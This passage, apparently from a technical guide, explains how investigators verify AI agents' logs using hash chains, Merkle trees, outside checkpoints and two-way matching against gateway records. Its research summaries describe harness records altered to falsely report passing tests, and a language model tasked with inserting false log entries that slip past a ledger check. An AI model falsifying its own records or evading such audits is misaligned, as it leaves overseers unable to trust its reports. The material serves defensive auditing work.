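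Separate tags still leave truncation possible. An intruder can delete the last 50 entries and leave 950 with valid tags. The key for entry 951 no longer exists, so the log cannot continue from there, but the intruder might hope that the auditor will accept a crash as the explanation. The remedy is to combine all the tags into one running value:

T_i = T_{i−1} ⊕ MAC(K_i, e_i)

The machine keeps the latest T. An intruder would have to recompute the authentication codes of the last 50 entries to remove them from T, but the machine has erased the keys needed to do that.

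Designers then have to decide how often to save the running value. An earlier system, KennyLoggings, stores it in readable form after every entry. Zhao and colleagues show that an intruder can cut such a log short, for example after entry 950, and present the value saved there as the final one. QuickLog2 prevents this by saving no intermediate values, but an auditor who finds a mismatch can't tell where the log was changed. Nitro saves encrypted copies at intervals. The auditor can recompute them all from the starting key, and everything up to the last copy that matches is unaltered. The current value exists only in memory, which gives investigators another reason to capture memory before they cut the power.

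Forward integrity doesn't protect entries written after a break-in, because the intruder then holds valid keys and can log anything. Kelsey also warned, in a message quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), that the method works only if the logging machine is trustworthy when it writes the entries. It therefore doesn't protect against an agent that already controls the logger when the agent misbehaves.

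The other limit is that anyone who holds K_1 can forge the entire log. If the operator generated K_1 and kept a copy, the tags can reveal an intruder's changes but not the operator's. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) replaces the shared secret with public-key cryptography, so an auditor can check the log without being able to forge it. An operator who secretly saved the first private key could still rewrite everything, so disputes with an operator require evidence held by someone else.

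### Merkle trees

An outside checkpoint makes a hash chain hard to forge, but checking a single entry against it takes a lot of data. To show that entry 500,000 belongs to a chain of a million, the owner has to supply 32 bytes for each of the 500,000 entries that follow it, or 16 megabytes in total.

In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach reduced this to a few kilobytes with a Merkle tree. The software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. That last hash, called the root, serves as the checkpoint.

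```
                    root
               /            \
         h(1-4)              h(5-8)
        /      \            /      \
    h(1-2)    h(3-4)    h(5-6)    h(7-8)
     /  \      /  \      /  \      /  \
    1    2    3    4    5    6    7    8
```

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. For entry 3, the owner supplies the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, h(1-2) and h(5-8). The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with the hash of entry 4 to get h(3-4), combines that with h(1-2) to get h(1-4), and combines that with h(5-8). If the result equals the root in the checkpoint, entry 3 was in the log when the owner issued that checkpoint. The auditor does not need to see any other entry, which matters when a log covers several customers.

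Doubling the size of the log adds only one hash to the proof. A log of a million entries needs a tree with 20 levels (2^20 is 1,048,576), so the proof contains about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Crosby and Wallach measured a proof of 3,100 bytes for a log of 80 million entries. It was larger partly because their tree also stores search data with each hash. They estimated that the equivalent proof for a hash chain would take about 800 megabytes.

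An inclusion proof covers only one version of the log. As *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) points out, an owner might add an entry today and remove it tomorrow. A consistency proof deals with this by showing that an old root and a new root agree on all the entries they share. Suppose an auditor received the root h(1-4) when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The owner supplies h(5-8), and the auditor checks that h(1-4) and h(5-8) combine to give the new root. Other sizes can take a few more hashes. Going from three entries to seven takes four: h(1-2), the hashes of entries 3 and 4, and h(5-7). The auditor builds the old root from the first two and the new root from all four.

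Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify secure websites, relies on both kinds of proof, and the method works there on a very large scale.

Merkle trees also let a log's owner delete old entries without destroying the evidence for the rest. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the software marks each entry that the owner must keep, along with every point above it in the tree. The hashes cover these marks. The owner can then delete any unmarked branch and keep only its top hash, which proves to an auditor that the branch contained nothing marked. In a test on four million entries, Crosby and Wallach kept only those from one computer, about 2 percent of the total, and the tree shrank to 2.3 percent of its original size. An investigator who finds a gap in such a log can establish whether the deletion followed the agreed rule, provided the software marked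 the entries correctly.

### Checkpoints and split views

Suppose the firm in the email case creates a split view by keeping two versions of the agent's log, one for its auditor and one for a regulator. The auditor's version contains the confirmation for tx-23, but the regulator's version leaves the email out. Each version has its own valid tree, and the firm signs both roots. Every inclusion and consistency proof succeeds within each version, so neither reader can detect the deception alone.

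Readers can detect that a firm has signed two incompatible histories of a log by comparing the signed roots in their checkpoints. If two roots cover the same number of entries but differ, anyone with the firm's public key can confirm that it signed both. The roots do not show whether the firm intended to deceive, because a server restored from an old backup can produce the same contradiction by continuing from an earlier point.

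Crosby and Wallach therefore require everyone who submits an entry to pass the resulting checkpoint on to auditors immediately. The auditors exchange checkpoints among themselves, or the owner publishes them where everybody sees the same value, for example in a newspaper. Different auditors can check different checkpoints, but the owner can tamper with the entries behind any checkpoint it knows nobody will ever check.

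A timestamping authority is a simpler outside party. The owner sends it a hash of the log, and the authority signs the hash together with the time. The signature proves that the log existed by then, which rules out backdating. But the authority will sign any hash it receives, so an owner could have two versions of a log stamped on the same day and later choose which one to show each investigator.

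A public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain, gives all readers the same list of checkpoints. The owner could still post a second version from another account, so readers have to know in advance which account counts. Bindschaedler and colleagues have the operator publish which account that is, and treat the earliest checkpoint for each batch of entries as the valid one. They argue that a public ledger is the only option that needs no prior agreement on a trusted intermediary. This advantage is limited, because the parties still need a reliable record, made before the dispute, of which account is the right one. They concede that where two firms already share an auditor, a timestamping authority or a transparency log (a public Merkle tree log run by a third party) may be cheaper and simpler.

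| Where the checkpoint is | Whom an investigator has to trust | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| With the log's owner, signed | The owner | The owner signs a new version |
| With an auditor or customer | That party | It loses the checkpoint or colludes with the owner |
| With a timestamping authority | The authority's key and clock | The owner has two versions stamped |
| In a transparency log | The operator of that log, and those who compare its checkpoints | The operator shows different readers different versions |
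| On a public blockchain | The network, and the record of which account is the right one | The owner delays posting or uses a second account |

Checkpoints stored outside the machine have to be frequent, because an intruder who takes over the machine can rewrite anything logged since the last one. With a checkpoint every 100 entries and one entry a second, up to 100 seconds of entries are exposed. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) suggests posting a separate checkpoint immediately for each important event, such as a human approval or an external tool call, and batching routine events.

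Brömme also cautions that a hash posted to the ledger shows only that the data existed by the time of posting, not when the event took place. If several agents post at the same moment, their order on the ledger may depend on fees and network delays. A compromised logger could also discard the real message and post the hash of a harmless substitute, and the substitute would pass every later check.

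### How an investigator verifies such a log

1. Obtain the checkpoints, and the starting key or public keys, from somebody other than the log's owner. If the operator supplies both the log and the checkpoints, a match shows only that the operator's files agree with each other.
2. Find out which entry format, hash function and checkpoint schedule the system used at the time, since a change of format alone can cause a false alarm.
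3. Recompute every hash or tag on a copy of the log, starting from the first entry. Check that the entry numbers have no gaps and that the times never run backwards.
4. Compare the results with every outside checkpoint, not just the latest. For a Merkle tree, verify the consistency of each checkpoint with the next, which exposes an owner who rolled the log back and let it grow again.
5. Locate the first mismatch and the last outside checkpoint that matches. The entries up to that checkpoint are unaltered. Later entries are unproven, which is not the same as false.
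6. State the period the result covers and who held the checkpoints during it.

If a trustworthy copy of the tree's intermediate hashes survives, an investigator can find one altered entry among a million in about 20 comparisons by following the branch that differs at each level. If only the root survives, the investigator can tell that the log changed but not where. In both cases, establishing the cause takes separate evidence.

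In the email case, somebody could have added the confirmation under Alvarez's name to the transcript afterwards. Suppose the harness had sent a checkpoint to an outside auditor every hour, tx-23 is timestamped 10:40, and the recomputed root matches the 11:00 checkpoint. This would show that the confirmation was already in the transcript at 11:00 on 6 March, which rules out a forgery made days later, when people began asking questions. Somebody could still have added it in the 20 minutes before the checkpoint, or the entry could have been false when the harness wrote it.

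The investigator's report might then read: "Entries 1 to 5,210 match the checkpoint that the auditor received at 11:00 on 6 March. No outside record covers the 38 later entries." This is more useful to a court than saying the log "passed verification", because the opposing lawyer can see whether the disputed entry falls inside the protected range.

### What the protection costs

Crosby and Wallach collected four million log entries from 13 university servers over 106 hours and replayed them 20 times to make a log of 80 million. On one core of an ordinary 2009 processor, their program added 1,750 entries a second, while the servers had produced about ten a second. Signing a checkpoint after each entry took 83 percent of the program's running time, and moving the signing to other hardware raised the rate to 10,500 entries a second. Storage was a greater burden than speed, because the tree added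 13.6 gigabytes to a 14.0-gigabyte log. The program produced 8,600 proofs a second for recent entries but only 32 a second for entries scattered across the whole log, because it had to fetch them from disk.

Logging every request programs make to the operating system is much more demanding. Zhao and colleagues ran seven stress tests on a 36-core virtual machine and counted the entries each logging system lost.

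| System | Adds cryptographic tags | Entries lost, lowest to highest of seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit | No | 0% to 5% |
| eAudit with tags added | Yes | 10% to 52% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0% to 2% |

QuickLog2 also used 16 to 895 percent more processor time. It adds its tags to Linux's standard logger, which discards entries when overloaded. Nitro's designers built its logging and cryptography together. They shortened the average entry in a mail-server test from 850 bytes to 24, and gave each processor core its own key and running tag so that the cores don't wait for one another.

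These losses go undetected if the logger drops an entry before computing its tag, because the remaining log still passes every check. If the tag has already been computed, the log fails verification and looks altered even though nobody tampered with it. An investigator should therefore find out how heavily loaded the machine was before relying on either result.

AI agents generate far fewer events than these tests did, so the time and storage needed to protect their logs are not a good reason to leave them unprotected. Sharif estimates that hashing and signing a record takes about 2 milliseconds, or roughly 20 seconds a day for an agent that writes 10,000 records daily. A year of such records would take up 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes. Each outside timestamp takes longer, 50 to 200 milliseconds, and the draft recommends requesting them in batches.

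### Log formats for AI agents

The 2026 proposals for agents mostly use old cryptography. They add a specification of what an agent's log should contain and who should write it.

The August revision of Sharif's draft specifies when records must be written, because an entry written after an email went out cannot prove that anyone checked the policy beforehand. Software must record a refusal before it takes effect. High-risk systems must write one record before any action that changes something outside the agent and another after the action is complete. If the second record is missing, an investigator would at least know where to look. The draft also recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, write the log for agents above its two lowest trust levels, and that somebody other than the agent's operator maintain the permanent copy.

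A field in each record indicates whether the software wrote the record before or after the action, but nothing in the chain verifies this. In the draft's own example, a record labelled as written before a sanctions check includes the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could have known until the check was over. The record's timestamp gives the time of the event, not the time of writing, so investigators need an outside timestamp or checkpoint to show when the record existed.

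Deletion for privacy reasons creates a more serious weakness. Sharif's format replaces a deleted record with a "tombstone" that contains the original record's hash, so the next record still has something to match. But nobody can recompute that hash once the content is gone, so the chain no longer connects the records before the tombstone to those after it. In an unsigned log, someone could turn one record into a tombstone, rewrite everything before it, and still pass the draft's verification steps. Investigators who find a tombstone should look for an externally held session hash, which would expose the change.

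The format is described in an Internet-Draft, not a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), though suppliers may call it one. The IETF publishes many of the internet's technical standards, but anyone can post an Internet-Draft on its site. The IETF's page for the March version of Sharif's document lists it as an individual draft with no publication stream and no intended status. The August revision lists its intended status as "Standards Track". It expires on 19 February 2027 unless Sharif renews it and, according to its own text, should be cited only as work in progress.

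Agent Flight Recorder, a research prototype built by Bindschaedler and colleagues, has about 1,500 lines of code. It combines a hash chain with a Merkle tree for every 100 events and posts the resulting checkpoints to a public blockchain. Each checkpoint also covers the previous one, so a missing batch breaks the sequence.

Every event has fields for the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. Other fields identify the documents and software the agent used and any other agent that delegated the task. The designers recommend that an approval carry a cryptographic signature tied to the specific action. In the email case, such a signature would be better evidence than a click in a chat window, unless the signing key was on Alvarez's unlocked laptop.

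The format leaves out the model's reasoning, on the grounds that it varies between providers, raises privacy concerns and may be covered by contracts that limit logging. Sharif's format allows only a hash of the reasoning. An investigator who wants to know why an agent acted still needs the harness's transcript.

Fixed fields make logs easier to search. In a simulated incident, searching the text of a plain log for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the structured log returned just the relevant entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues designed both the incident and the queries, so practising investigators may see a smaller difference.

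Recording an event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. At the paper's assumed fees and currency price, posting checkpoints for 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network that settles its transactions on Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The timing figures come mainly from simulated agents, with a check on 38 events from real coding runs.

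In the tamper tests, the full system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split view. Those results depend on the posted checkpoints, because an intruder with full control could rebuild the chain and the trees as easily as the toy chain above. The system cannot detect actions that bypass the recorder. Its designers hope to narrow this gap with hardware attestation.

The blockchain holds only 32-byte checkpoints, so the operator also has to preserve the encrypted events themselves. If the operator loses them and no other copy exists, the checkpoints still prove that a log existed, but nobody can recover its contents. The recorder encrypts each event under a separate key, so the operator can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand without revealing the rest.

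## Finding out whether records are missing

A log can pass every check described so far and still omit the event that matters, because hash chains, signatures and checkpoints protect only the entries that reach the log. Investigators therefore need separate evidence of completeness, even after they have established the log's integrity.

An outside checkpoint can expose the deletion of an entry it covers. But if the software never wrote the entry, the entry count and latest hash are the same as if the event had never happened, so the checkpoint still matches.

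### Two histories that leave the same log

Zhao proves that reading the agent's log, however carefully, cannot solve this problem. For example, an investigator may need to check the claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March had a grant. Two histories are possible, identical except that one includes such an email that had no grant and that the agent's log omits. The log is the same in both histories, so the investigator cannot use it alone to determine whether the claim is true.

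| | History 1 | History 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails the agent sent | a, b | a, b, c |
| Emails with a grant | a, b | a, b |
| Agent's log | a, b | a, b |
| Gateway's log | a, b | a, b, c |
| Is the claim true? | Yes | No |

An auditor who reads only the agent's log has identical evidence in both histories, so any fixed rule gives the same answer in both. Calling the claim true would be wrong in History 2 and calling it false would be wrong in History 1, so a rule that never gives a wrong verdict, which Zhao calls a sound rule, must leave the question open. Stronger cryptography would not help, because the signatures and checkpoints for a and b would also be the same in both histories. An auditor who also reads the gateway's log can tell the histories apart, because that log contains c in only one of them.

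The argument also applies to approvals. If only the agent's own interface recorded that a person approved an email, the same records could exist even if nobody had approved it.

Zhao's proof uses a simplified model. The audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may omit actions from its log but never logs an action it did not take. Independent writers, such as the gateway and the authorisation server, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. An approval recorded for a signed-in account comes from the account's holder.

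Any of these assumptions can fail in practice. For example, the last one fails if someone else uses Alvarez's unlocked laptop. The negative result still holds, because dropping an assumption only adds possible histories, and a single history in which the claim is false makes it unsafe to confirm the claim. But the independent records then prove less than they do in the model.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

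Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim that every action in some period met a policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that at least one action broke the policy. It is supported if every recorded action met the policy and there is evidence that the records captured every action in the period. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor should name the record that would have settled it.

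Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. Suppose the agent sent 500 external emails with attachments in March, and the claim is that it had a grant for each one. One authenticated email without a grant contradicts the claim, even if the records of the other 499 are lost. To support the claim, the auditor has to match all 500 emails to grants and have good reason to believe the agent sent no others.

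When the violation is that something is missing, like the grant for tx-23, even a contradiction depends on a complete record. That record may have to start well before the action, because the firm's policy allows a person to approve several documents for one recipient in advance. If grants stay valid for 30 days, the authorisation server's log has to be complete from 4 February to the moment of sending on 6 March.

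If the server numbers its grants consecutively, an unbroken series across those 30 days is good evidence that it lost none of them. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) propose similar numbering for agent systems. Recorders outside the agents' control would number the entries on each channel, such as tool calls or messages between agents, so that a dropped entry leaves a gap. The method works only for channels that somebody records, so the operator would publish a list of the known unrecorded channels before the system starts. A court could then distinguish records that were never made from records that have gone missing. Numbering offers little protection against somebody who controls the recorder and can renumber the entries, unless an outside party holds a checkpoint.

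### When the independent record is unreliable

If the gateway sometimes drops entries, an email sent without a grant could be missing from both the gateway's log and the agent's, so a perfect match between the two would no longer support the claim. If the authorisation server drops entries, a properly approved email looks like a violation. If the gateway logs one delivery twice, or under the wrong account, the agent's log appears to be missing an email that the agent never sent.

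Failures like these are common enough that an investigator should check for them. AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging*, which documents a log of requests to Amazon's S3 storage service, warns that an entry may arrive long after the request, arrive twice or never arrive. The log is meant to give customers an idea of their traffic, not a full account of it. The documentation also says that usage reports in the billing system may include requests missing from the log, so an investigator can compare the two.

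Other gaps come from software faults. Microsoft lost several weeks of security logs for some cloud customers after a bug in its monitoring software began to disrupt uploads on 2 September 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*. Microsoft told customers that the failure was unrelated to any security compromise. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) reported a narrower gap. From at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Microsoft's tool for building agents did not log certain administrative actions related to how agents were shared, published and logged, and to how users signed in to them. An investigator who finds no record of such an action in that period cannot conclude that nobody took the action, or that somebody deleted the entry.

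Investigators can test the gateway's log by looking up emails that another source, such as the recipients' mailboxes, confirms were delivered. If some of them are missing, the absence of another email from the log proves little.

### Four emails at the gateway, three in the agent's log

In Zhao's case, the gateway logged the fourth email, but the agent's signed log lacks it and the authorisation server has no grant for it. The email broke the policy if the agent sent it, but falls outside the claim if a person using the same account did, because the claim covers only what the agent sent. Zhao therefore treats the email as undecidable until another record identifies the sender.

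Each possible explanation predicts different traces elsewhere.

| Explanation | Where to look |
|---|---|
| The agent sent the email by a route the harness does not log | The gateway's record of which program connected; the operating-system log of the agent's machine |
| The harness failed to write the entry | Crash reports; the model provider's copy of the agent's requests and replies |
| Somebody deleted the entry and rebuilt the chain | Backups, and any checkpoint held outside the firm |
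| A person used the agent's account | Login records, and the network address of the computer that connected |
| The gateway logged one email twice | The message's unique identifier; the recipient's mailbox |

Nobody outside the firm holds a checkpoint for this log, so someone could have rebuilt the chain and its signatures would still be valid. A checkpoint would have distinguished deletion from the other explanations only if the outside party had received it after the harness wrote the entry and before anyone removed it.

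Zhao recommends that the gateway record which program sent each email, which would probably have settled the question in minutes. The gateway could also check each email for a grant before delivering it, so that an email without one never leaves the firm.

Whatever the investigator learns about the fourth email, tx-23 still contradicts the March claim as a whole. Without tx-23, the claim would be undecidable, because the auditor could not show that every email the agent sent had a grant.

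### Matching two logs in both directions

Financial auditors face the same problem when a company leaves sales out of its books. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a US auditing standard, states that an auditor cannot find omitted items by sampling the recorded ones. To find unrecorded sales, they can start from the shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the accounts.

An investigator does the same with an agent by checking that each email in the gateway's log also appears in the agent's log. This finds emails missing from the agent's log. Checking in the other direction finds emails that the agent recorded but the gateway did not deliver. The investigator needs to do both checks, as this invented example of one day's records shows.

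| Recipient | Attachment hash begins | Gateway's log | Agent's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| counsel@example.org | 9f2c | 10:15:22 | 10:15:20 |
| counsel@example.org | 9f2c | 10:48:07 | No entry |
| press@example.net | 41ab | 13:30:41 | 13:30:39 |
| client@example.com | 7d10 | No entry | 16:20:09 |

Each log contains three emails, so comparing the totals would not reveal a discrepancy. Matching the emails individually leaves one unmatched entry in each log. The email at 10:48 is missing from the agent's log. The email to client@example.com, which appears only in the agent's log, may have stalled in a queue or left by a route that avoids the gateway, or somebody may have invented the entry. A route around the gateway would be the most serious possibility for the audit, because the gateway's log would then no longer cover every external email.

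The 10:48 email is easy to miss because it has the same recipient and attachment as the one at 10:15. If the matching software checks only whether the agent's log contains a similar email, it will match both emails to the 10:15 entry. The software should therefore match each entry to no more than one entry in the other log.

The best way to match records is by an identifier that both systems record for the same action. Without one, investigators can combine the recipient, the attachment's hash and the time. In this example the agent's clock appears to run about two seconds behind the gateway's, so the software has to allow for a small time difference. It will pair unrelated emails if the allowance is too large, and report records as missing when they aren't if it is too small. Clock differences can also affect which emails fall within the period, because an email sent just before midnight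 on 31 March may carry an April date in the other log.

Investigators should decide on the period, the matching rule and the acceptable exceptions before looking at the unmatched entries. Otherwise they can easily explain away each awkward entry with a new exception.

### An experiment with a log kept outside the harness

Zhao has not tested the method on real records. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested two-way matching on working agents. They modified how aider, an open-source coding assistant, saved the model's replies to its history file, then ran it on 14 programming tasks. In 14 runs, the modified software left out the model's first reply. In another 14, it added a statement the model never wrote, saying that the model had rerun the tests and they had all passed.

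A hash chain over aider's own record verified in all 28 runs. It was bound to verify because it covered whatever aider wrote, true or false. Dai and colleagues also kept a second log, the ledger, outside aider. A separate program passed all messages between aider and the model and copied them to the ledger, while the test environment recorded which programs ran and which files changed. Comparing the two records in both directions revealed all 14 omissions and all 14 false statements. The counts were the same when the researchers repeated the runs while preventing aider from writing to that part of the ledger or contacting the model by another route.

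They describe this as their easiest test, since they knew in advance what was false. In a harder test, they altered copies of 115 records from five harnesses and had the software examine each copy alone, as an auditor would have to. It found 109 of the alterations, including 43 of 44 omissions, but it also raised false alarms on 37 of the 115 unaltered records. Adding exceptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself reduced the false alarms to one. The researchers added some of those exceptions after reading the records, so the lower figure is weak evidence of how the method would do on new ones.

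The researchers therefore fixed every rule in advance, then ran three of the harnesses 84 more times with a different model. The software found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for invented entries raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records, which is the best evidence in the paper that the method would work in a real audit.

The check for omissions found real gaps in some unaltered records. SWE-agent, another open-source coding agent, had left 37 of the model's 412 tool calls out of its saved record, affecting 19 of 28 runs. It had rejected 21 of the missing calls because the model made several at once, and 14 because they contained a setting it does not accept. The other two remain unexplained. SWE-agent notified the model of the rejections but saved neither the calls nor its own replies. An investigator using these records to find out what the agent had attempted would have had an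 incomplete account, with no sign that calls were missing.

People are poor at spotting omissions by reading. Twenty volunteers examined the altered and unaltered versions of 115 records. Three volunteers judged each version, and the majority verdict counted. They detected 16 of 46 omissions and wrongly flagged 11 of the 115 unaltered versions.

The researchers then gave a language model the matching rules and the ledger, and asked it to add false entries that would go undetected. The software caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the record, because it checked only whether the ledger contained that sentence. A stricter rule, which generally lets each ledger entry account for only one entry in the record, caught every attempt in a second round of 50. It also raised false alarms on 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness, where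 the original rule had raised none.

A further weakness of a ledger of messages to and from the model is that it includes any false information the harness gives the model. In a separate experiment, the researchers changed the output of failing software tests to a pass before it reached either the model or the harness's record, so the ledger also contained the false result. The test environment had separately logged each program's exit code, a number that indicates whether the program succeeded. These codes revealed the false result in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

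These results come from coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and they depend on the operator of the ledger being honest. An operator who can rewrite both logs can make them agree. The model provider's records offer some protection against this. For the 84 later runs, the researchers retrieved the provider's records of all 708 calls to the model, and every one matched the ledger exactly. The harness never sends the last tool's output in a run back to the model, so the only outside evidence for that output is the exit code.

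Few investigators will find such a ledger. Dai and colleagues examined the code of 16 agent frameworks and found that none kept a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Investigators will more often have to rely on systems that log the agent's actions for some other reason, such as the mail gateway.

### What a random sample can establish

Software can usually check every record in one electronic log against another. Sampling is useful when each comparison takes a person's time, for example when the investigator has to ask recipients for their copies of emails. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, also had to estimate how complete a set of records was when it examined agent transcripts from the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion.

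Suppose the investigator picks n events at random from the independent record and finds all of them in the agent's log. If a share p of the events in the independent record is missing from the agent's log, the probability of this result is about (1 − p)^n. The largest share that is still reasonably compatible with it, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

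The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the investigator samples 300 emails and finds them all, the upper bound on the missing share is about 1%. Finding all of a sample of 3,000 lowers the bound to about 0.1%. If one of the 300 is missing, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

The bound holds only if investigators draw the sample at random from a source that includes the omitted events. Three hundred emails drawn from the agent's own log would not reveal missing records, because the log already contains all of them. Three hundred from the first week of March would not reveal an omission in the third week. Even a random sample from the gateway excludes emails that bypassed it.

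A small percentage can also mean many events. If the gateway delivered 12,000 emails from the agent, an upper bound of 1% still allows for 120 missing entries. A sample of 300 would have only a 2.5% chance of including any particular email, so in a dispute about a single email the investigator should look for that email directly.

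## Examining logs that have no cryptographic protection

Most logs that investigators receive are ordinary text files or database tables, with no hash chain and no outside checkpoint. *memorywire* (2026) proposes a common format for AI agents' memory, and its audit log is a typical case. The software keeps the log in a SQLite database, a single file on disk. It only adds rows to the log, but anyone who can write to the file can change or delete them. The designers plan to link the rows with hashes in the next version.

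A log without cryptographic protection can still be good evidence, because computers record the same activity in many places and a forger has to alter all of those records consistently. Investigators look for inconsistencies within the log and between the log and nearby files, recovered deleted data, and records on other systems. Nearly every inconsistency can have an innocent cause, which investigators have to rule out before they call it tampering.

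### Inside the log

This invented extract comes from an agent's log. The harness numbers every entry and writes a "heartbeat" at the start of each minute to show that it is running.

```
4101  10:38:00  heartbeat
4102  10:38:41  tool call: read press-kit.pdf
4103  10:38:42  tool reply: 212 KB
4104  10:39:00  heartbeat
4107  10:40:03  tool reply: email accepted
4108  10:39:58  approval by alvarez
4109  10:41:00  heartbeat
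```

Entries 4105 and 4106 are missing, and so is the heartbeat for 10:40:00. Entry 4107 is a reply to a request to send the email, but the log does not contain that request. The heartbeat and the request would account for the two missing entries. A crash could have destroyed both, because many programs buffer new entries, holding them in memory and writing them to disk in groups. But the harness would normally log its restart after a crash, and this log continues without a restart entry.

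The approval's timestamp is earlier than that of the entry above it. If separate parts of the harness handle approvals and email, the approval may have waited in a queue and reached the log late. The investigator can test this by checking whether other approvals are also out of order. If this is the only one out of order, someone may have later replaced another entry with it.

Windows also numbers the entries in its event logs in sequence. A missing range of numbers is weaker evidence of deletion than the samsclass.info course slides suggest. trackr.live's *EventRecordID Gaps Catch Crude Deletion* points out that Microsoft does not guarantee an unbroken sequence, and that a sudden shutdown can lose buffered entries. Database tables often skip a number when an operation fails halfway. Velociraptor's *Windows.EventLogs.RecordIDCheck* searches Windows logs for breaks in the numbering and for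 long periods without entries. Its documentation warns that machines that were switched off can cause false alarms.

Timestamps that run backwards can mean that somebody changed the clock. In *Was the clock correct?*, Vanini, Hargreaves and colleagues (2024) set a test machine's clock back by almost four hours and then used its web browser. In the browser's history, visit 117 is timestamped 16:55:34 and visit 118 is timestamped 13:21:29, so the visit numbers preserved the true order although the times did not. Daylight saving can also make times in a local-time log run backwards in autumn, when an hour repeats, and it leaves a gap in spring, when an hour is skipped. American clocks went from 2:00 to 3:00 on 8 March 2026, so such a log has no entries for the hour between.

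Investigators also look for events that should recur, such as a nightly backup. On the machines that Vanini and colleagues used, Windows checked its clock against a time server about every nine hours, so a check at an odd interval could mean that somebody had changed the clock. A laptop that was asleep would also break the pattern.

Inconsistent formatting can reveal a manual edit. If the harness records timestamps to the millisecond and one entry's timestamp has only whole seconds, the investigator needs to find out what wrote that entry. A software update can also change the format, but it would normally affect every later entry of the same kind.

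Finally, a log may show an event without its cause, such as a logout without a login. The login may simply be older than the oldest surviving entry, or the administrator may have set the system to log only some kinds of event.

### Files around the log

The file system, which organises the files on a disk, records when each file last changed. If a log's last entry is from 6 March but the file last changed on 9 March, something wrote to the file after logging had stopped. An administrator may have opened the file and saved it without editing anything. A new file can also have an old time, because some copying and backup programs preserve the time of the original. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a review of how security software treats time, therefore requires investigators to rule out such harmless operations and clock errors before they count a mismatch as evidence of manipulation. A date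 of 1 January 1970 may only mean that a program never set the time, since many systems count time from that day.

Windows also keeps a change journal, a list of recent changes to files by name and type. The journal has a limited size and loses its oldest entries first. The ioi-framework's *Security Event Log Clearance and Repopulation* (2025) reports a test in which somebody cleared the Windows security log and then used the machine normally, so that new entries filled the log and it appeared continuous. However, Windows had written event 1102, "audit log cleared", into the new log, and the change journal showed that the log file had suddenly been cut short. Administrators sometimes clear a full log for legitimate reasons, so the investigator should check which account cleared it and whether a maintenance record explains it.

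Log rotation, in which the system closes the current log file and starts a new one, is the most common reason for missing history. According to Elcomsoft's *Forensic Analysis of Windows 10 and 11 Event Logs*, the current security log on a busy server may cover only a few hours or days, with older entries in archive files. If a firm's policy is to keep those archives and some are missing, either nobody enforced the policy or somebody removed them. Investigators can also compare when each file ends with the rotation rule. If the system starts a new file every midnight, a file that ends at 15:12 needs an explanation, such as a restart.

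Investigators can test a log more directly by comparing it with backups and snapshots. A log that only grows should begin with exactly the same entries as any older copy, apart from those that rotation has removed. If the backup from the night of 6 March has a tool call as entry 4108 but the current log has Alvarez's approval there, the change happened after the backup. A tool that removes personal data from old logs could also cause a difference, but it would probably affect many entries in the same way.

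Altering a running machine creates new traces. *Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering for Improved Digital Forensic Event Reconstruction* (2025) studied ten university students who had two weeks to make two events on a Windows computer appear in the opposite order. Many realised that their tools and changes had left further traces, and tried to deal with those too. The students concentrated on the records that were easiest to change. The study is small, but it supports giving more weight to records that few people know about or can alter, such as the change journal, than to a text file.

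### Deleted data beneath the log

Deleting a file marks its space as free but leaves the contents in place until new data overwrites them (Wagner, Rasin and Grier, *Database image content explorer*, 2016), though solid-state drives usually erase them much sooner. Investigators can search this unallocated space for pieces of old logs. The pieces are often damaged, and *Automated Windows Event Log Forensics* (2007) presents a tool that repairs one common kind of damage in recovered Windows logs. Log rotation routinely deletes old logs, so finding a deleted log is not suspicious in itself. It becomes important if its entries differ from the surviving version or belong to a period that the system should still have on file.

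Databases similarly mark rows as deleted and reuse the space later. A deleted row in the audit log of *memorywire* would be notable because nothing in the program's code deletes rows from that table. The investigator would still have to ask whether an administrator had removed old entries under a retention rule.

Wagner, Rasin and colleagues built DBDetective, a program that uses these remnants to find operations missing from a database's audit log (*Carving Database Storage to Detect and Trace Security Breaches*, 2017). It reads the raw storage without going through the database software and recovers both current and deleted rows. It then tries to match each deleted row to a logged deletion and each current row to a logged insertion or update. Any unmatched row is evidence of an operation that the log does not contain.

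One test of DBDetective used a table of 100,000 products and two deletion commands, one of which was missing from the log. The missing command had deleted two rows and the logged command ten. DBDetective recovered all 12 rows and matched 11 of them to the logged command. One of those matches was wrong, because a row deleted by the missing command also met the logged command's conditions. The remaining row matched no logged command, which was enough to show that a command was missing.

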